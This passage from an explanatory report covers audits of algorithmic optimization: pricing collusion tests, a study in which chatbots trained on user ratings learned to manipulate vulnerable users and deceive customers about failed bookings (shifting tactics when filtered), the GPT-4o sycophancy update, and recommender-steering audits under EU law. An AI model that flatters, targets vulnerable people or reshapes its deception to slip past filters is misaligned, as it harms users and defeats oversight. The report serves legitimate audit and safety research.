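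| First seller's price | Chance of a sale | Profit if the cost is 0.10 | Profit if the cost is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

If the first seller's cost is 0.10 and it always charges 0.60, its regret is 0.1755 − 0.1694 = 0.0061, or nearly 4 percent of its profit. If the auditor believes the cost is 0.30, then 0.60 is the best price in the table and the regret is zero.

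In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues found this weakness when they simulated sellers without memory. The sellers also experimented with random prices, and the auditor had to estimate demand. For the seller whose true cost was 0.10, estimated regret was about 0.012 at that cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered costs up to 0.30 plausible. The researchers conclude that a regulator must also investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry.

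The swap rules matter because a weaker test, which compares a seller's record with the best single fixed price, can miss collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognize buyers who value neither product above 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the weaker test, but it fails the stronger one because replacing every 0.66 price with 0.60 would have earned more.

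A log doesn't record what would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit therefore requires sellers to use every price occasionally and to record how likely they were to choose each one. Each sale at a price the seller charges 1 percent of the time then counts as 100 sales. The 2025 version can also audit sellers that never use some prices, and it assumes that demand at those prices was as high as the data allow.

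Either way, the audit needs a lot of data. With 19 possible prices, each either unused or charged at least 1 percent of the time, the 2025 paper's guarantee requires about seven trillion rounds to separate regret below 0.003 from regret above 0.006 with 95 percent confidence. That is a worst-case figure, but the simulation gave informative estimates after a million rounds.

Regret measures the immediate profit a seller gave up, much as steering in a feed might show up as posts with unusually few predicted clicks. But it doesn't show why the seller gave it up. A seller that avoids price cuts because its rival would retaliate has positive regret, and so does one that never learned that price cuts are profitable. The difference may not matter to a regulator, since buyers pay the same high price either way, but an auditor looking for strategy would still need a test like the forced price cut.

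### What courts and regulators have done

American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement to find sellers liable for collusion. The Supreme Court has described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Sellers could therefore be acting legally even if their pricing programs learned to punish each other's price cuts.

The authorities have acted mainly where people share software or data. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. That same year, San Francisco banned the use of algorithms to set rents. Hartline and colleagues object that such a ban also excludes software that would make the market more competitive. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice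 Department warned companies that saying "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies could subpoena pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Investigators could then force price cuts, which they can hardly do with human managers. Hartline and colleagues reply that the test inputs may differ from those in the real market, and that a company could hide the behaviour from testers, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. Tests could also miss coordination because, as the rematching experiment suggests, software that coordinates with one particular rival may look competitive against a stand-in.

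### Chatbots that single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots trained on ratings from their own users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round of training, they used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

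At first, the researchers made every simulated user give high ratings to certain harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and theft in therapy-style conversations and told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

They then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2 percent from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a version where half of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to rely on a favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. When the users' opening messages gave no clue, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable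 users and 20 percent of those with others.

Average ratings would hardly reveal a model that gives harmful advice only to vulnerable users. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8 out of 10 and harmful advice 1, while vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and harmful advice 9. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a model that always gives good advice averages 7.92, and one that gives harmful advice only to the vulnerable averages 8.02. In an A/B test, the second model would look like a slight improvement.

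The therapy chatbot mostly exploited the way some people already rated replies, which Williams and colleagues call feedback gaming, but another setting was closer to steering. Users asked whether to try something risky, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead, so it earned part of its reward by changing what they did. The researchers built the link between taking the risk and giving higher ratings into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

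### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Those tests were unreliable even without the safety examples, since the trained model scored no worse than the original when 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

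Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, this filtering only changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging customers from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Comparing near-identical users was more revealing. The researchers gave the model the same user twice, changing only the character traits in the notes, and it encouraged the harmful behaviour in one case but not the other. Reading the reasoning the model wrote before replying was less helpful, because it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

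All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. The experiments are strong evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when a few users reward it, but they don't show how many real users would reward it.

### The GPT-4o update

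The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

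OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

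Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

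By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because, much like the new reward, it measured whether users approved in the short term. The outer loop and the training inside it therefore both favoured agreeable answers. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results are good.

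This was unintended optimization, but neither of OpenAI's accounts contains evidence of steering, in which the model would change people so that they approve more later. A reward for approval is enough to explain the flattery.

### Why feeds are harder to judge

The pricing experiments depend on a benchmark that recommendation feeds don't have. An economist who knows costs and demand can calculate the competitive price and show that a seller is charging more. To calculate what a feed would show if it weren't manipulating users, an auditor would have to know what each user's interests would have been without the feed. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed as a substitute, but a good recommender would not choose items at random.

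Chatbots have a different advantage, because a reader can recognize some harmful replies, such as one that encourages a gambler to steal medicine, without knowing anything about the training. Subtler influence is harder to recognize. The model that filtered the booking conversations had explicit instructions to look for deception, and its input showed that the bookings had failed, but it still let through many attempts to put customers off. When a feed steers its users, each post may be harmless on its own.

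## How could an auditor with inside access test a whole pipeline?

An auditor with inside access could list the loops that tune a pipeline, work out how changing users might improve each loop's results, and then use retraining and long experiments to test whether this happens. The six steps below combine methods that researchers developed separately, and no published audit appears to have carried out the whole sequence.

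For example, an invented video app has a ranking model that predicts whether a user will finish each video. A reinforcement learner sets the ranking weights and earns more reward the sooner users return, much like Kuaishou's retention system. Staff launch new versions after two-week A/B tests. The designers want people to come back because they enjoyed the videos. The auditor suspects that the app brings them back partly by showing cliffhangers, videos that break off before the end, until checking for the next part becomes a habit.

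### List the loops and name the unwanted routes

The auditor first lists every process that uses a measure to select among options. For each process, the auditor records the measure, how far into the future results count, how many versions compete, and how often they compete. The list includes staff decisions, because a launch meeting where staff consider retention is an outer selection loop.

An auditor can use these records to estimate roughly how much a loop can change behavior. Suppose staff test ten versions at a time, and a version's retention score has a correlation of 0.1 with how strongly it builds the checking habit. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the version with the best retention increases habit-building by about 0.1 × 1.54 = 0.15 of the standard deviation between versions. That would be too small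 to notice in a single launch, but after twenty launches it would add up to about three standard deviations if each round started from the last winner and new versions varied as much as before.

Steering would be much less likely if no loop measured anything beyond the next response, though Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning experiments show it would still be possible. Finding a longer loop is only weak evidence of steering, since nearly every company looks at retention.

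The second step is to draw a causal influence diagram for each loop and ask the designers which routes to the measure they would accept. In the example, one route runs through enjoyment and the other through the checking habit. The designers should answer before seeing any results, so that the results don't sway them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) similarly builds an audit around scenarios of possible harm.

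Each unwanted route also needs a measurable sign. For the checking habit, this could be how often people open the app after midnight and leave within a minute. If showing more cliffhangers to a randomly chosen group increases these visits, and the visits raise the reward, then the incentive is present, though the learner may not have found it yet.

### What the logs hide

Looking for such effects in existing logs would be easier, but logs can show an effect where there is none. Suppose heavy users return within a day 90 percent of the time and light users 50 percent of the time, whatever they watch. Heavy users account for 80 percent of cliffhanger views and 20 percent of other views, because the recommender has learned who finishes cliffhangers. The return rate will then be 82 percent after a cliffhanger and 58 percent after other videos, even though cliffhangers don't affect whether anyone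 returns. An auditor could adjust for heavy use, but not for differences between users that the logs don't record.

Logs can also hide real differences between two policies. Engineers often test a new model offline by scoring it on recorded behaviour. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) explain that this is unreliable because the log contains only items that an earlier policy selected, while a live model has to score a much wider range. They trained a playlist ranker for Spotify with a penalty on how much its representation of an item revealed about the user, to remove associations that earlier recommendations had created. The new ranker did about as well as the existing one offline, but it substantially increased listener engagement in a live test with millions of users.

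An auditor who compares a steering policy with a harmless one on logged data could also see no difference. The best remedy is to show some users randomly chosen videos and analyse those views separately.

### Run the training code where steering would show

The third step is to run unit tests on the company's real training code, using environments such as Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where a myopic learner should defect. The auditor replaces the users with the test environment but keeps everything else, including how the code reuses old data and chooses between versions. If learners cooperate only when an outer loop is running, that loop can select for influence over future data.

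A few clean runs prove little. If an auditor saw no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 clean runs.

The app's retention learner would fail these tests by design, because it is supposed to count future visits. The tests are more useful for components that should be myopic, such as the ranking model. Even for those components, a failure shows only that the code can exploit an easy opportunity, and real users may not offer one.

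The fourth step is counterfactual retraining. For the retention learner, the auditor could remove the link from exposure to later behaviour by crediting each recommendation with the later visits of a different user who had a similar history but saw something else. Visits then follow the same overall pattern but no longer depend on what the feed showed. Outer loops compare whole versions, so testing them requires simulated users, preferably fitted to data from random recommendations.

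If the retrained policy shows fewer cliffhangers, the original had learned to show them for their later effects. Those effects could include enjoyment, which the designers accept, so the auditor also needs a simulated run in which cliffhangers can please people but can't create the habit. If cliffhangers become rarer in that run too, the habit was part of the reason training favoured them, unless the simulator models habit formation incorrectly.

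Chance differences between training runs complicate the comparison. Suppose the auditor trains three policies with the link and three without it, and measures how often any two policies choose different videos. There are ten ways to divide six policies into two groups of three. The strongest possible result is for the real division to show the largest gap between groups, but this would happen one time in ten even if the link had no effect. With four policies of each kind there are 35 divisions, so that chance falls to about 3 percent.

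Where the two policies disagree, the auditor can also use the ranking model's predictions, which outside auditors lack. These let the auditor find cases in which the original policy passed over a video that the user was more likely to finish, and the user then came back sooner. Pipelines also pass over such videos when they explore at random, so the auditor must exclude cases where the choice was random.

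### Change the simulated users

The fifth step tests whether the pipeline adapts when its actions have different effects. The auditor changes the simulated users so that cliffhangers annoy them and delay their return, retrains every loop, and checks whether cliffhangers disappear. If cliffhangers disappear, the policy depends on how videos change people. A myopic pipeline might pass or fail for an innocent reason, because it would learn from users whom the videos had changed.

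Ward and colleagues' test of intention deals with this problem. The auditor simulates users who develop the checking habit at the same rate as under the original policy, no matter what they watch. The pipeline should then show fewer cliffhangers only if it had been showing them to create the habit.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue generally for tests of this kind because two systems with the same score can behave very differently. They cite work on walking robots in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well as learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. Cherep and colleagues also warn that failing to detect an ability doesn't show that it is absent. A pipeline that doesn't adapt in the simulator may have had too little training.

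### Follow real users for months

The last step is a long-run holdout, which keeps some users on an older or simpler system for months so that slow effects can appear. The auditor could compare users on the current pipeline, users on the version retrained without the habit route, and users on a newest-first feed.

If both versions of the pipeline build the habit equally, the habit is probably a side effect of showing people what they like. If only the current version builds it, and its users also return sooner, there is a strong case for steering, because the result links a difference in training to a change in real users that raises the reward. The retrained version should keep learning during the test. Otherwise its recommendations will go out of date, and that alone could explain why its users return less often.

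At the end, the auditor gives everyone randomly chosen videos for a week or two. This separates lasting changes in people from the immediate effects of different feeds. Giving everyone the same recommender wouldn't work, because it would use the groups' different histories and keep showing them different videos. Even with random videos, notifications from accounts that people followed during the experiment could bring them back. The auditor must also count everyone who started, including those who left. Otherwise, a feed that drives away people without the habit will seem to have created the habit.

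Slow effects are usually small, so holdouts need many users. For two equal groups, the number required in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power.

| Difference in standard deviations | Users needed in each group |
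|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.08 if they had formed two equal groups. Kuaishou's test of *PROMISE* could in principle detect a difference of 0.0009. Only a platform can easily run an experiment large enough to find subtle changes.

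Averages can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a feed changes 2 percent of its users by half a standard deviation, the average changes by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the auditor needs 157,000 users per group to detect it. If the auditor can identify the vulnerable 2 percent in advance, 63 of them per group would be enough. But the auditor has to name the subgroup before seeing the results, because searching through twenty subgroups would produce one false alarm on average.

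Holdouts can harm the people in them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10 percent of users. TikTok had withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. On a platform with 100 million users, a 10 percent holdout would contain 10 million people, about 250 times as many as the auditor needs to detect a difference of 0.02. An auditor should keep holdouts as small as the calculation allows and never withhold safety features from them.

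### When both groups train the same model

Ordinary A/B tests can badly underestimate steering because both groups usually supply data to the same models. Suppose a new version of the app gives its users a taste for cliffhangers. The shared ranking model learns from their data that people finish cliffhangers, and starts showing more cliffhangers to the control group. The control group then develops the taste too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

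Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. They argue that a test should preserve the feedback between an algorithm and its own data but cut the feedback between the two algorithms. This suits an audit for steering, which looks for a system that benefits from its influence on its own data. Their model gives each user's outcome as

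outcome = β + δM + Σ wγ

Here β is the direct effect of the user's version, and M is the number of items available, each worth δ. The sum covers all other users, where w is how much another user's data affects this user's recommendations, and γ is the effect of that data, which depends on both users' versions.

For example, suppose the new version directly strengthens the checking habit by 0.01 standard deviations. If everyone used it, the models would also learn from the changed behaviour, which would add 0.02, so the true effect of a full launch would be 0.03. The table shows what three tests would measure if each version had half the users and the number of items made no difference.

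| Design | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Both groups train the same models | 0.010 |
| Data-diverted | Each version learns only from its own group | 0.020 |
| Clustered | Similar users get the same version, and 80 percent of the learning happens within clusters | 0.026 |

Adding users to the ordinary test would make its estimate more precise without correcting the error. The data-diverted test is also flawed, because each version has only half the data it would have after a launch. A third option divides the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own items, but this leaves each version with fewer items to recommend.

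Clustering reduces precision because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike. It multiplies the required number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 431,000 users per group.

Brennan and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test's estimate of how often people chose an item was nearly ten times the true figure, because one algorithm benefited from the other's exploration. All three alternatives reduced the bias, and clustering reduced it least.

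Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a large live recommender. A test in a quarter of countries promoted recently published items. In the other countries, people viewed more recent items if their tastes overlapped more with those in the test countries. They caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

### What auditors and regulators have examined

Platform teams could carry out all six steps, since they have the code, the users and the test records. Outsiders depend largely on the law, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives them the most relevant powers. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Act's strictest rules cover platforms that at least 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from their recommenders, and pay for an independent audit every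 year under Article 37.

None of the published audits, risk reports or Commission findings described here appears to have examined whether a recommender chooses posts because of how they will change users. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. They looked at the parts on user control over recommendations, the protection of minors and targeted advertising, but not at how the audits treated systemic risk.

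YouTube's auditors tested user control by changing the settings and confirming that the recommendations changed. Meta's auditors confirmed that users could find and change the settings. TikTok's auditors, from KPMG, said they "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to the recommender during the audit period. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors reported such limits, while platforms with similar gaps in evidence passed.

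The audits followed a standard whose methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. The same can't be assumed of a recommender that keeps retraining. The standard does include re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure to check that it works as documented. That doesn't seem to rule out retraining a model. The EU's audit rules require sufficient and reliable evidence but set no specific thresholds, so auditors have some freedom to try it.

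Article 38 also requires these platforms to offer a feed without profiling. People who choose that feed probably differ from those who don't, so they may not be a valid holdout group. An auditor could randomly invite users to try it, but if only 5 percent accepted, the average effect across everyone invited would be a twentieth of the effect on those who accepted. Detecting a difference of 0.02 among those who accepted would then take 400 times as many users as if everyone had accepted, or about 15.7 million per group.

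Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated the companies' own risk reports this year and that generative AI now appears across all kinds of harm. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Not all of the 2026 reports were public by 1 December.

TikTok came closer to addressing steering in its 2025 report, where it acknowledged that recommendations may narrow what people see and contribute to longer use. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found little in the report on what users were shown after a first video, or whether such sequences prolonged engagement. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos that its rules allow. The report cited removals of videos that broke the rules as evidence that risks were under control, but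 those removals don't measure how well the spacing works.

### The Commission's findings

The European Commission examined recommender design in several cases in 2026, and its findings are all still preliminary. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July, again naming personalised recommendations.

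The February case came closest to the question of steering, because a retention system rewards later behaviour such as opening the app often. But the Commission asked whether TikTok had assessed the harm, and didn't say in its public statement whether any training process or launch test rewarded frequent opening.

On 6 November the Commission turned to "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed keeps showing similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and other experts. Martin reports that one official told reporters the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Testing without that access is reasonable for a case about harm, since repeated exposure can hurt people whatever the reason for it, but it would not be enough to establish steering.

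The Commission thinks the feed simply treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest and responds with more of the same, which requires no plan to change anyone. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". If the findings stand, it could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this is the fifth preliminary finding against the company, with no far-reaching consequences so far.

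According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to make changes that include no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and testing its algorithm regularly. Both could help an auditor. If TikTok switched off the signal for randomly chosen groups at different times and kept their training data separate, auditors could measure how much of the narrowing depends on it.

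### Researchers' access to company data

Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, under detailed rules the EU adopted in 2025. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, notes that researchers had asked for records of the platforms' own A/B tests. Those records would help with the first step because they could show which measures platforms used to decide past launches, and records of long holdouts would help with the last step.

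By the time of Weller's talk in mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, study a systemic risk, have no commercial interests and meet strict data-security standards. They must also apply separately for each platform. The Irish regulator decides most cases because most of the platforms are established in Ireland.

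Researchers whose request is approved might still not get the data an audit needs. Neither the Act nor its 2025 rules define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregated data can't show which candidate videos a recommender passed over. Retraining would also require the training code and a lot of computing power, so even with an approved request, researchers would probably need the company's cooperation for the middle steps.
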